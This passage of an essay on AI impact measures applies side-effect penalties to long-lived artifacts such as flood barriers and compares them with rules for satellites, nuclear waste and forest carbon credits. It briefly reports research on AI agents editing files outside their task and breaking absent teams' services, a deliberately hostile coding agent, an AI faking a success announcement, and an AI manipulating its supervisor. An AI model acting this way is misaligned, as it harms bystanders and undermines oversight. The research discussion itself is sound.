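It seems better to include these effects in the forecast and then ask who bears the harm. The victims of a converted generator didn't choose anything, and their loss is no smaller because the bomb-maker acted freely. The newcomers on the plain bear most of the flood risk themselves, and they also get the benefits of living there. A benefit of 0.0027 a year to each of the 1,850 households would cancel the barrier's 5 units of extra loss. A family that knows the risk presumably expects to gain more than the 0.01 a year it will lose to flooding on average.

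This reasoning fails if the family misunderstands the risk. Suppose each household gains 0.004 a year by moving to the plain and believes that the barrier never fails. It will move and lose 0.006 a year on average. Together, the newcomers lose 11.1 units a year through this mistake. The households chose freely, but their choice gives the designer little reason to discount the harm, especially if the designer's advertising encouraged the belief.

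People's free choices can also harm existing residents. Ouazad and Kahn estimate that by 2010 the Black share of the population in neighbourhoods with levees was 2.6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. In their simulation of a one-decade levee, prices rose as white households moved onto the floodplain, and Black households were worse off from the second to the seventh decade. Because nobody in the simulation misused the levee or misjudged its purpose, a model that covered only misuse would not have predicted this harm. A measure of flood losses would not have included it either.

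## Setting the limit and leaving room for the intended effect

The designer now has one number for the impact of each candidate design, but someone still has to decide how much impact is acceptable. They can use a penalty weight, a ceiling that rejects every design above a certain impact, or a shared budget that caps the total impact of many artifacts. Nearly all the published work concerns penalty weights for agents, so the discussion of barriers below is inferred from that work.

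### Two barriers and one weight

Suppose the designer can build a permanent flood barrier worth 10, a removable one worth 9, or nothing, which is worth 0. On the day of release, relative reachability gives the permanent barrier an impact of 0.33 and the removable one an impact of 0.033. With a penalty weight of λ, the scores are

permanent: 10 − 0.33λ

removable: 9 − 0.033λ

The removable barrier has 1 unit less value than the permanent one and 0.3 less impact, so it scores higher when λ is above 3.3. It also scores higher than building nothing until λ reaches about 270. This range is wide enough that a designer could easily choose a λ within it.

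After a town has grown up behind the barrier, the impacts are 0.44 and 0.26. The removable barrier now avoids only 0.18 of impact, so the weight must be above 5.6 for it to be chosen. If the weight is above 35, the removable barrier is no longer worth building.

| Penalty weight | Best choice, using impact at release | Best choice, using impact after settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Permanent | Permanent |
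| 4 | Removable | Permanent |
| 20 | Removable | Removable |
| 100 | Removable | Nothing |
| 300 | Nothing | Nothing |

The highest weight that works is 81 times the lowest on release day, but only about six times the lowest after settlement. A designer who looked only at release day might therefore choose a weight of 4 or 100 with some confidence, though neither would work after settlement.

These ranges assume that the designer has thought of a removable barrier, because the penalty only affects how proposed designs rank. If the permanent barrier is the only candidate, it scores better than building nothing at any weight below 23, even after settlement.

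Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight also has to convert units. If the designer measured value in money instead of flooded households, the same weight would mean something quite different. Lindner and colleagues also quote a loose interpretation from the work on AUP, in which the weight reflects how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. By that interpretation, the weight should be higher for a novel artifact than for a familiar one.

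### Lowering the weight until something happens

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be safe to find a weight by starting with a very high one, at which an AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. After a million steps at which the AI does nothing, the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that with a fixed step size, the search may always skip the useful range.

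This happens with the two barriers if the designer uses the impacts after settlement, starts at a weight of 400 and divides by ten each time. The best choice is to build nothing at 400 and 40, and to build the permanent barrier at 4. The removable barrier is best only at weights between 5.6 and 35, which the designer never tries.

Lowering the weight in smaller steps would solve the problem here, but not always. If the removable barrier were worth only 5, it would beat building nothing only at weights below 19 and beat the permanent barrier only at weights above 28, so it would never be the best choice. However slowly the designer lowered the weight, the best choice would switch from building nothing to building the permanent barrier at 23.

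Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper objection is that people may notice what an AI has done, report it and discuss it, which might affect economic policy or the whole future development of AI. If every useful action has such consequences, no weight on the impact penalty is safe, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. People are also likely to hear about a flood barrier that works, and other towns may copy it.

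A designer can guarantee that some weights allow a useful plan but no catastrophe, but only by knowing something about the dangers. Suppose no plan can be worth more than 1, some useful plan is worth at least 0.3 with an impact of at most 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing at any weight below 0.3, while a catastrophe can do so only at weights below 0.1. A designer who starts above 0.3 and never cuts the weight by more than a factor of three at a time will therefore reach the useful plan first. This is another reason to cap the task reward, because a catastrophe with an unlimited reward could beat doing nothing at any weight. The argument fails if some catastrophe scores only 2 on the impact measure, which could easily happen if the forecast leaves out the relevant chemistry.

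Artifacts have an advantage over agents here because other people can inspect a designer's plans before anything is built. Someone may have to run an agent to see what it does at a lower weight, but a designer can recalculate the best barrier for each weight on paper. If the best design suddenly becomes dangerous at a lower weight, it does no harm as long as the inspectors recognize the danger.

### A ceiling instead of a price

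Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can stand in for a constraint. In optimization theory, the weight acts as a Lagrange multiplier. At the right value, an agent penalized for its impact makes the same choice as one that must keep its impact within a fixed limit. A designer could therefore choose the limit first and then look for the matching weight.

With only a few designs to choose from, a ceiling may have no matching weight. For example, a ceiling of 0.3 on the impact after settlement rules out the permanent barrier and allows the removable one, even if the removable one is worth only 5. As shown above, no weight gives that result.

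A ceiling is also crude because it ignores differences in impact below the limit, so a design with an impact of 0.29 and a value of 9.1 would beat one with an impact of 0.01 and a value of 9. It also rejects any design above the limit, whatever the benefit, which could rule out a vaccine. The date of measurement matters as much here as it did for the weight. The removable barrier is well below a ceiling of 0.1 on release day, but its impact later rises to 0.26.

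Some limits can be set as rules, without a number. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trains small language models to follow rules such as asking the user before any irreversible action. Such rules are easy to check, but the models followed them less reliably with tools they had not seen in training. In an early version, the models had learned to associate asking with the names of particular tools.

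In *Towards a new impact measure*, which set out AUP in 2018, Alexander Turner proposed a unit for the limit on an agent's impact. The agent gets a device that makes one paperclip, and the unit is its estimate of the impact of using the device. Its total impact may be at most N units. In case making a paperclip is unusually disruptive, the designer can instead use the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions. The agent might try to enlarge the unit to give itself more room, so any action that it expects will do this carries a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the most it can gain from the whole task.

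A designer can start with N at 1 and increase it slowly. A small N might be enough for an agent that fetches coffee. A flood barrier has as much impact as a great many paperclips, and someone would still have to decide the maximum number to allow.

### A budget for many artifacts

Limiting each artifact's side effects does not necessarily limit their combined side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the individual decisions of a series of low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch for one particular problem.

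Suppose ten towns along a river each build a barrier that raises the water at a village downstream by 2 centimetres in a flood. Each barrier would meet an individual limit of 3 centimetres, but together they raise the water by 20 centimetres. A shared limit of 10 centimetres would allow only five of the barriers.

The river authority could give the budget to the first five towns that apply, but those may not be the towns that need it most. It could instead charge for each centimetre. If the barriers are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, only the five towns with the most to gain will pay a charge between 2.5 and 3 units per centimetre. The charge is a penalty weight that applies to every town. If an eleventh town appeared, the charge would have to rise to keep the total within the same budget.

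The combined effect of several barriers is not always the sum of their separate effects. Two barriers on opposite banks might narrow the river and raise the water by 7 centimetres instead of 4. The authority therefore has to forecast the effect of each new barrier together with all the existing ones. Someone also has to keep track of the budget after the designers leave, because a barrier uses its share for as long as it stands.

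### Exempting the output

A useful artifact is meant to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that designers usually understand the good effect they want much better than the bad effects they fear, so exempting the good effect may be easier than listing the bad ones.

Their simplest exemption is the one for the AI's own message. If O is that message, the impact becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | on, O) − P(V_w | off, O)|

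where V_w is a list of facts about world w, as in the "twenty billion questions" proposal. Both probabilities assume that the same message goes out. To make this possible in the world where the AI is off, a backup system sends a random message, which has a tiny chance of being identical to the AI's.

If the message is the plan for a flood barrier, builders in both worlds have the same plan and build the same barrier. By year 40, the two plains are equally crowded and equally at risk. The measured impact is zero, although releasing the plan has raised losses by 5, so the exemption removes the protection that an artifact needs.

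### Conditioning on success

A narrower exemption covers only the success of the task. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The impact measure considers only worlds with that announcement, and compares those in which the AI was on with those in which it was off and the owners got lucky with a random tip. The AI isn't penalized for making its owners rich, because they get rich in both cases. Taking over the stock exchange would still count as impact.

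This works only if success is reasonably likely without the AI. They suggest a choice among 1,000 stocks, where the announcement means that the recommended stock did best. A random choice would succeed one time in 1,000. The AI then acts as a "probability pump", raising the probability of an outcome that could have happened anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein also stress that the announcement must not be the AI's goal, because an AI with that goal could fake the announcement or force the owners to make it. The announcement is a safe sign of success only in a world without the AI, and the penalty keeps the actual world close to that world.

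For the flood barrier, the announcement could be that the plain has stayed dry for 40 years. The chance of this is 67 per cent with the barrier and 0.9^40, or 1.5 per cent, without it. In worlds where the plain stays dry, it has 2,000 households in year 40 with the barrier and perhaps 150 without it, or somewhat more if a lucky dry spell also attracts people. The dryness is therefore exempt, but the settlement still counts as a side effect, as the designer wants.

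The designer needs to choose the announcement carefully, though. The plain stays dry in every world under comparison, so flood losses over the 40 years are zero with or without the barrier. The measure will miss the main harm unless the designer looks at the risk from year 41 onwards. The method also works poorly for an artifact that does something otherwise impossible. If a drug is the only possible cure for a disease, there is no ordinary world in which the patients recover without it.

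### Harmless parts that combine

Armstrong and Levinstein's third method divides the work between AIs. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. The job is therefore split between two AIs, one calculating the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate changes almost nothing there, and each AI can do it. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

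Each AI still has a reason not to hide anything dangerous in its coordinate, because that would have a large impact even with the other AI off. But the method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other. Each would then have to act as though the other were off while seeing that it was on, and nobody can predict how either would behave.

The same reasoning lets harmful artifacts through. Suppose one firm makes a movable gate for the barrier and another writes a program to control it. The gate and the program do nothing without each other, so each has zero impact when measured alone, but together they could flood the village upstream.

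If an evaluator instead assumes that the other part already exists, they attribute the whole flood to each part and count it twice. Neither calculation gives the right total, so the evaluator has to assess the combination. This is difficult when the parts come out years apart, or when one of them is a general-purpose component with thousands of uses. The builders of the two AIs in the laser example knew what they wanted the combination to do, but a firm that publishes a component usually doesn't know what others will combine it with.

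### A weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, avoids choosing the weight in advance. A strong language model proposes actions and rates how useful they are. Weaker models then score each action, for instance on honesty or harm. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the ones they give to a cautious default action. After each decision, the weight changes:

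new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With α at 0.1, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.9η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.1η, so the weight is steady when about one action in ten does harm.

The researchers tested this on a text adventure game that labels unethical choices, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

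| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The limit barely reduced performance in this game, because ethical choices often earned good rewards. It reduced performance much more in a coding test with 300 real software problems, in which a strong agent was sometimes deliberately hostile. With no penalty, the system accepted harmful changes in 55.0 per cent of cases and solved 29.0 per cent of the problems. With a target of 10 per cent, it accepted harmful changes in 9.7 per cent of cases but solved only 15.3 per cent of the problems. It solved almost as many, 12.0 per cent, when it always chose the most cautious option.

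The paper proves that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires a default action known to be safe and a loss observed after each decision. The paper also acknowledges that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

These conditions are hard to meet for artifacts. If a loss takes D further decisions to appear, the guarantee loosens by D divided by the number of decisions so far. Suppose a company builds one flood barrier a year and learns after 40 years whether each one did harm. After 100 barriers, the delay adds 40/100 = 0.4 to the permitted rate of harm, so a target of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and half of the barriers could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee sets no limit on harm from the first barrier. The method would work better for a company that releases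 small software updates every day and hears about faults within hours.

### Changes that harm an absent team

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to the problem of things left behind. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two coding agents in a shared software project, each with its own task and files. An agent that needed a change to a file it didn't own had to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer then became unavailable.

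The agent that owned the file could still make the change as a favour, although nobody told it to help and it earned nothing for helping. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team, which never spoke or acted. There was always a safe way to make the change. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them.

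Across four models, the agents did at least one favour in 58.8 per cent of runs, and 43.7 per cent of the favours on trap tasks were harmful. The harmful share was at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ranged from 25 to 75 per cent for the other three models.

The researchers then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6-Luna, using 20 runs of ten trap tasks for each condition. They penalized harmful favours in one condition and gave the agents feedback on downstream errors in two others. Raw feedback listed the files the agents had edited in the last round, while causal feedback identified the exact code that broke the tests. The last two columns below give numbers of favours, converted from the published percentages.

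| Condition | Favours granted | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Harmless favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also made the agents a little less helpful overall, though they did more harmless favours than before. Causal feedback had the lowest share of harmful favours, mainly because the agents did more favours in total. The number of harmful favours was about the same, at 36 with feedback and 34 with the penalty. The advantage of feedback was that the agents did 31 more harmless favours than with the penalty.

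A stricter rule that agents edit only what their own task required stopped both the favours and the harm completely, but agents that needed a change were stuck. Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer worked much less well, because file owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. Favours fell from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, and about 44 per cent of the favours on trap tasks still did harm.

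This is the nearest available test of a penalty on things left behind, since the absent team has to live with files that somebody else changed. But the agents did ten tasks in a row and remembered what had happened, so they could learn from a penalty or an error message, which someone who designs one flood barrier and leaves can't do. The experiment also can't show whether a penalty works when no safe alternative exists, or when the absent people change their behaviour in response. And because the researchers had tests for the absent team's services, they could penalize a harm they had already defined, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work without a list of harms.

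### Tests before trusting a limit

Researchers have collected small test cases for impact measures, including the ice age and hurricane cases described earlier. Each describes a situation and the behaviour a good measure should produce. Several can be adapted for artifacts.

In one case, an agent that has already broken one of two vases should still walk around the other. Similarly, a limit should still count the damage from a second barrier after the first has ruined the fishing. In another case, a limit must allow some irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette or grinding wheat to make bread.

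In two of the cases, an AI influences people. In the first, it could persuade people to build machines that devour the world instead of building them itself, and a good measure should count this as the AI's impact. In the second, an AI expects its supervisor to order something drastic the next day, and it can manipulate the supervisor into asking for something minor. The collection's author believed that every published method would fail this second test in its default form, though a commenter wasn't sure the stepwise baseline would. A barrier's designer could raise the same problem by publishing reassuring flood maps to stop the town from ordering larger works.

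The designer can also add a decoy to the candidates, a design with an enormous benefit and a side effect that everyone agrees is unacceptable. If the permanent barrier were worth 100 instead of 10, it would score about 91 at a weight of 20 and win. A designer who saw the decoy win would know to cap the benefit or add a ceiling.

Two requirements from an older list are especially useful for artifacts, though the list's author no longer endorses it as a way of grading measures. The designer should know the largest impact the limit allows before switching anything on, and the verdict shouldn't depend on how the designer describes the world. Relative reachability fails the second requirement. With the longer list of ten kinds of town, the weight on release day must be above 13, instead of 3.3, to select the removable barrier, so a weight of 5 selects the permanent one.

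An impact measure can meet nearly all the requirements on such a list and still be useless. In a comment on *Towards a new impact measure*, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of them, even though an agent with that penalty would never do anything. Any set of tests should therefore include a few useful, fairly harmless artifacts that the limit must allow.

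### The case for pessimism

In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Turner asked other researchers why they doubted that impact measures would help. Several answered, in different ways, that separating the physical changes that matter from the countless ones that don't requires knowing what people value. Daniel Filan suspected that teaching an AI this distinction would need as much human input as teaching it human values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. Evan Hubinger similarly objects in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that a sufficient measure would have to capture basically everything people might care about.

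Shah doubted that a measure could be safe, useful and objective (independent of human values) at once. Wei Dai made a related point about AUP, which aims mainly to prevent catastrophes. An AI that avoids only catastrophes might still cause ordinary harm, so people couldn't safely use it to invent a better widget. This objection is serious for artifacts because most of them are meant for ordinary uses like this. A limit that stops only catastrophes would allow the flood barrier despite its 5 units of extra loss.

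Krakovna shared some of these worries but replied that a measure can depend on human values as long as it is easier to specify than human values as a whole. On AXRP (2021), she described side-effect research as "minimalistic value alignment", which tries to capture a general rule about what people don't want. In the earlier discussion, she mentioned a method that learns what to leave alone from the starting state of the world, without any human input. On the flood plain, houses on stilts would be evidence that people have already taken trouble to keep the water out. But this method can't learn much about the interests of 1,850 households that haven't arrived yet.

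Another reply is that critics often expect impact measures to do too much. Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes more limited uses. A penalty could make an AI cautious while it is still learning what people want, then fade out as the evidence grows. It could also limit an AI only during testing, or restrict an AI built for one narrow job. Studying impact could also clarify related ideas even if nobody ever uses a penalty. Barnett concedes that an AI with an impact penalty may not be able to compete with AIs that have none. Similarly, the maker of a removable barrier worth 9 may struggle to compete with a rival who offers a permanent one worth 10, unless the same limit applies to both.

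A penalty that fades out is little use for a wall, because the wall's designer won't be there to relax the limit. Testing suits artifacts better. A company could release an app to 1,000 people under a strict limit and measure its effects before offering it to everyone. A flood barrier is harder to test this way, since a short stretch can show whether the concrete holds but not whether 1,850 families will move in behind the full barrier.

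## Rules already applied to long-lived devices and projects

Regulators have already had to choose baselines, time horizons and assumptions about people for things that outlast their makers. Some did so decades ago, so there is some evidence of how well their choices worked. The rules for satellites, buried nuclear waste, forest carbon credits and environmental review are useful here, though nobody wrote them as impact measures and reading them that way is an inference.

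### Satellites after their missions

A dead satellite no longer responds to commands, but above about 700 kilometres it can stay in orbit for hundreds of years, and a collision can break it into a cloud of fragments. NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* (2021) sets limits for the agency's own missions, and NASA's *Update to NPR 8715.6, Orbital Debris Mitigation* (2024) confirmed that document as the accepted standard. The Federal Communications Commission licenses commercial satellites in the United States, and its July order, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), puts similar limits into a new rulebook.

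| Quantity, for each satellite | NASA missions | FCC licences outside geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of colliding with an object of 10 cm or more | Under 0.001 | 0.001 or less |
| Chance that small debris prevents disposal | Under 0.01 | 0.01 or less |
| Time to fall out of low orbit after the mission | 25 years at most | Designed for 5 years at most |
| Chance that disposal succeeds | 0.9 or more | 0.9 or more |
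| Chance of a casualty on the ground | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 or less |

For debris that a mission releases on purpose, such as a sensor cover, NASA also adds up the years each piece spends in low orbit. The total may not exceed 100 object-years for each spacecraft or rocket stage, and no piece may stay up for more than 25 years. A spacecraft could therefore release four pieces that last 25 years or five that last 20. NASA chose 100 because debris at that limit has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an average working spacecraft.

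The baseline needs no forecast, because without the launch none of these objects would be in orbit. Few artifacts are so simple.

For collisions with large objects, NASA uses the approximation

P ≈ F · A · T

where F is the number of large objects that cross each square metre in a year, A is the satellite's average cross-section and T is its time in orbit. Suppose that F is 0.000004 and A is 10 square metres. The satellite uses up the whole allowance of 0.001 in 25 years, but only a fifth of it in 5 years. Because F includes the debris that other missions have left, a more crowded orbit reduces the time that any new satellite may stay there.

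The formula also shows why a device that speeds up disposal may not reduce the collision risk. A sail that doubles a satellite's area might bring it down in half the time, which leaves A · T unchanged. A project that plans to use such a sail must show that the sail significantly reduces the collision risk, or that hitting the sail would not break up a spacecraft.

Debris near geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, can remain there for many thousands of years. When NASA calculates the collision risk for a satellite in a long-term storage orbit, it counts only the first 100 years. This limit is partly a convenience, because the calculated chance of a collision over an infinite time is always one. Like discounting later years, a cut-off keeps the total finite, but it counts a collision in year 99 in full and ignores one in year 101.

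Regulators have also shortened the time that satellites may stay in low orbit after their missions end. NASA justified a limit of 25 years as long enough to keep costs down and short enough to limit the growth of debris over the next century. In 2022 the FCC decided that leaving satellites to come down over decades was no longer sustainable, and cut the limit to five years. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) put the new limit into effect for satellites that end their missions in or passing through the region below 2,000 kilometres and will make an uncontrolled re-entry.

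### Building the clean-up into the satellite

Explosions have been the main source of hazardous debris. Leftover fuel caused many of them, and some rocket stages blew up as long as 23 years after launch. NASA therefore requires that a craft have a chance of explosion below 0.001 during its mission and be designed so that it can be made safe afterwards, for example by burning or venting its remaining fuel, releasing its pressurized gas and disconnecting its solar panels from its power system. Like a spring on a door, these measures offset a danger from something that was only a means to the craft's purpose. NASA credits their worldwide adoption with significantly slowing the growth of debris.

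Disposal can also move a danger from one place to another. A satellite that falls out of orbit no longer threatens other spacecraft, but parts of it may land on someone. NASA limits this risk separately, using a casualty area:

D = Σ (0.6 + √A_i)²

Here A_i is the cross-section in square metres of each piece that reaches the ground with enough energy to injure a person, and the 0.6 allows for the size of a human body. The expected number of casualties is the casualty area D multiplied by the average population density under the orbit. A single piece of 1 square metre has a casualty area of 2.56 square metres, but splitting it into four pieces of 0.25 square metres each raises the total to 4.84. NASA therefore suggests using one container to hold the parts that will survive the fall.

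The use model is also very simple. NASA assumes that everyone under the orbit is outdoors, though some will be inside. It doesn't forecast how people will respond to the satellite, which seems reasonable because the satellite doesn't affect where they choose to live.

If an operator plans to steer a craft into an empty stretch of ocean, NASA multiplies the chance that the manoeuvre fails by the casualty risk of an uncontrolled fall. A craft with a 10 per cent chance of failure can therefore have a casualty risk from an uncontrolled fall of up to 1 in 1,000. This rule is a good model for other artifacts with a planned shutdown, since the designer gets credit for the plan only in proportion to its chance of working.

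### Limits for one satellite and fleets of thousands

The FCC lets operators count the collision risk as zero for any period in which they will steer a satellite effectively to avoid large objects. An operator that expects to do this until re-entry could count the whole risk as zero, although the same rules allow a one-in-ten chance that disposal fails.

All these limits apply to individual satellites. The FCC chairman said in a statement that the new rules should let companies operate at the scale of "hundreds of thousands of satellites". If 100,000 satellites each barely met the limits, operators could expect 100 collisions with large objects, 10,000 failed disposals and 10 casualties on the ground. Most satellites should do much better than the limits, but the rules set no shared limit to stop the totals from growing.

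NASA asked the FCC to consider an extra criterion for large constellations, that their satellites use engines to come down and stay able to dodge other objects until they are very low. The FCC declined, partly because neither agency had clearly defined "large". NASA's 2021 standard does define it, as 100 or more working spacecraft, and sets these constellations a goal of a 0.99 probability of successful disposal. Reaching that goal would cut the 10,000 failures to 1,000.

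The FCC's draft would have had operators certify that their satellites will leave orbit within five years. Companies objected that they couldn't guarantee events outside their control, so operators now certify that they will design and operate their satellites to leave orbit in that time. They must file a supporting plan, but the FCC doesn't have to review it before granting a licence and relies mainly on public comment and penalties for false statements.

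A penalty imposed afterwards works only if the company still exists and the fine is large enough to matter. In 2023 the FCC issued its first fine for space debris, $150,000, to the television company Dish. Dish had planned to retire its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and stopped at about 122 kilometres, and the fine could not change its orbit.

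Compliance is better for rocket stages. The European Space Agency's 2025 *Space Environment Report* found that about 90 per cent of those in low orbit were meeting the old 25-year limit. As of 2021, NASA knew of no casualties from a falling spacecraft, but this is weak evidence about a risk of 1 in 10,000 per re-entry.

### Nuclear waste and the next 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico holds waste from the production of nuclear weapons, about 655 metres down in a bed of salt. The salt creeps and should eventually close around the waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the main limits in 40 CFR Part 191 and explained how to apply them to WIPP in 40 CFR Part 194, which it issued in 1996.

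The EPA limits the total radioactivity that escapes in the first 10,000 years. Each substance has its own limit, such as 100 curies of plutonium-239 for every million curies of long-lived waste in the repository. (The curie is a unit of radioactivity.) The operator divides each predicted release by its limit and adds the results:

R = Σ (release_i / limit_i)

R must have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 1 and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 10. For example, R would equal 1 if 50 curies of plutonium-239 and 50 curies of americium-241, which have the same limit, escaped for every million curies in the repository.

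These two limits cover a difference that doesn't show up in an average. An average loss of 20 households a year on the flood plain could mean 20 households every year or 2,000 once a century. A limit on the chance of a very bad outcome can separate these cases, and a designer could add one to an impact measure fairly easily.

Like NASA, the EPA counts everything that escapes from the artifact, without subtracting what would have happened otherwise. But it used a kind of no-release baseline to judge whether its limits were reasonable. When it first issued the limits in 1985, it estimated that a large repository that met them would cause no more than 1,000 cancer deaths in 10,000 years. It said this was comparable to the risk from the original uranium ore if nobody had mined it.

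The EPA applies no discount, so a curie that escapes in year 9,000 counts as much as one that escapes in year 1. The choice of 10,000 years is harder to defend. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected the same horizon for a different repository, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law required the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found that the greatest risk might come much later. In 2008 the EPA extended that site's limits to a million years, with a looser limit on radiation doses after the first 10,000.

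### Who might drill into the waste

Nobody can predict how people will live in 10,000 years, so the EPA requires WIPP's operator, the US Department of Energy, to assume that society stays as it is at the time of the application. The department must still forecast changes in climate and geology. The fixed assumption about society prevents arguments about future governments and technologies, and it stops an applicant from reducing the predicted harm by assuming a cure for cancer.

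The main danger is that somebody drills for oil or gas without knowing about the waste. The EPA requires the department to base its estimate on the rate of deep drilling in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the previous 100 years, and to assume that drilling happens at random places and times. The EPA excludes deliberate attempts to reach the waste. For mining nearby, it sets the chance at 1 in 100 per century, or 63 per cent over 100 centuries.

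The department may count on fences and guards to keep people away for at most 100 years, however long the government promises to maintain them. It may in principle count on warning markers for several hundred years, but only to partly reduce the chance of drilling. In its original application, the department claimed that markers would prevent 99 per cent of drilling between years 100 and 700, but the EPA refused to give any credit for them.

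This caution contrasts with the FCC's treatment of steering. It may be right to give an operator credit for controlling a satellite over a mission of a few years, but not for guarding a site over a hundred generations. The flood barrier is in between. If an evaluator gave full credit for maintenance for 100 years and none afterwards, the rise in flood risk behind an unmaintained barrier would only be delayed by a century.

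Drilling has already increased, despite the assumption that society stays the same. The original application used a rate of 46.8 deep boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years, or about 4.7 for a waste area of a tenth of a square kilometre. The basin then had an oil boom, and by the 2019 application for recertification the rate had roughly doubled. The department could correct the figure because it must apply for recertification every five years, but this requirement ends when the site closes.

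WIPP's worst accident so far happened in February 2014, within its first 15 years, when a drum burst underground and released a small amount of radioactive material to the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had mistakenly packed the waste with an organic cat litter, which reacted with nitrate salts in the drum. The accident was unrelated to drilling, and the rules for the next 10,000 years did not prevent it. WIPP stopped accepting waste for about three years.

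### Forest carbon credits and the owner's forecast

The developer of a forest carbon project gets credits for preventing deforestation, and companies buy them to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on a no-project baseline, a forecast of how much forest would have disappeared without the project:

credits ≈ predicted emissions without the project − emissions with the project

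Developers also deduct an allowance for deforestation that merely moves elsewhere, and set aside some credits in case the forest burns.

Suppose a developer predicts that 200 hectares of forest would disappear without a project, and only 50 disappear with it. The developer gets credit for saving 150 hectares. If only 60 would really have disappeared, the project saved 10 and received 15 times as many credits as it should have. Nobody can observe how much forest would have disappeared without the project, and the developer earns more from a higher forecast.

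In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) tested such forecasts for 26 projects in six countries. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar places without a project, chosen to match the project's past deforestation. They then used later deforestation in those places to estimate how much would have occurred in the project area without the project. This is a better comparison than a single unprotected forest.

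Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The researchers could compare credits with estimated emissions savings for 18 of the projects. These 18 could have produced 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million, about 6 per cent, matched a real reduction in emissions.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that the study used unsuitable data, which produced badly matched control areas, and that calculation errors biased it against finding that projects worked. A synthetic control is also an estimate, and a poor match can distort it. For example, if its forests were harder to reach than the project's, they would have been less likely to be cleared anyway, and the project would look less effective than it was.

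Other evidence suggests that projects can help and still receive too many credits. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) compared 40 projects in nine countries with similar forest elsewhere. Deforestation was 47 per cent lower in the project areas over the first five years. Suppose 100 hectares would have been lost without a project and 53 were lost with it. The project saved 47 hectares, but a developer who had forecast a loss of 200 would get credit for 147, more than three times as many.

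This can happen even when developers are honest. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low by chance, but projects with high forecasts earn more and are more likely to go ahead, so the credits on sale will tend to come from projects whose forecasts were too high.

Verra, the largest organization that certifies such credits, adopted a new method called VM0048 in November 2023. Verra now supplies regional deforestation data and risk maps, and uses them to allocate a share of the expected loss to each project. Developers no longer choose the comparison area, and they must update the baseline every six years instead of every ten. This removes the most obvious opportunity to inflate a forecast, though Verra still earns a fee for each credit it issues.

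Even an independent forecast can be wrong. If a new government halved deforestation across a region, a baseline from earlier years would credit every project there with the government's work. Updating the baseline often limits this error, but a flood barrier gets only one assessment before release.

### Environmental review and where the chain stops

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The study must compare the project with alternatives, usually including "no action". Since a 2023 amendment, the law itself has mentioned a no-action alternative and required agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In 2025, a White House council withdrew its detailed regulations on these reviews.

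Under the council's 1981 guidance, the no-action baseline depends on whether a project is new or already exists. For a new project, no action means that the project doesn't happen, but the forecast should include what other people would predictably do instead. If refusing permission for a railway would lead somebody to build a road and send more trucks along it, the forecast should include the trucks. The same approach would cover a town that put up its own embankments because nobody built a flood barrier. For an existing programme, no action can mean carrying on as before, so that a dam isn't judged against the unrealistic assumption that it suddenly disappears.

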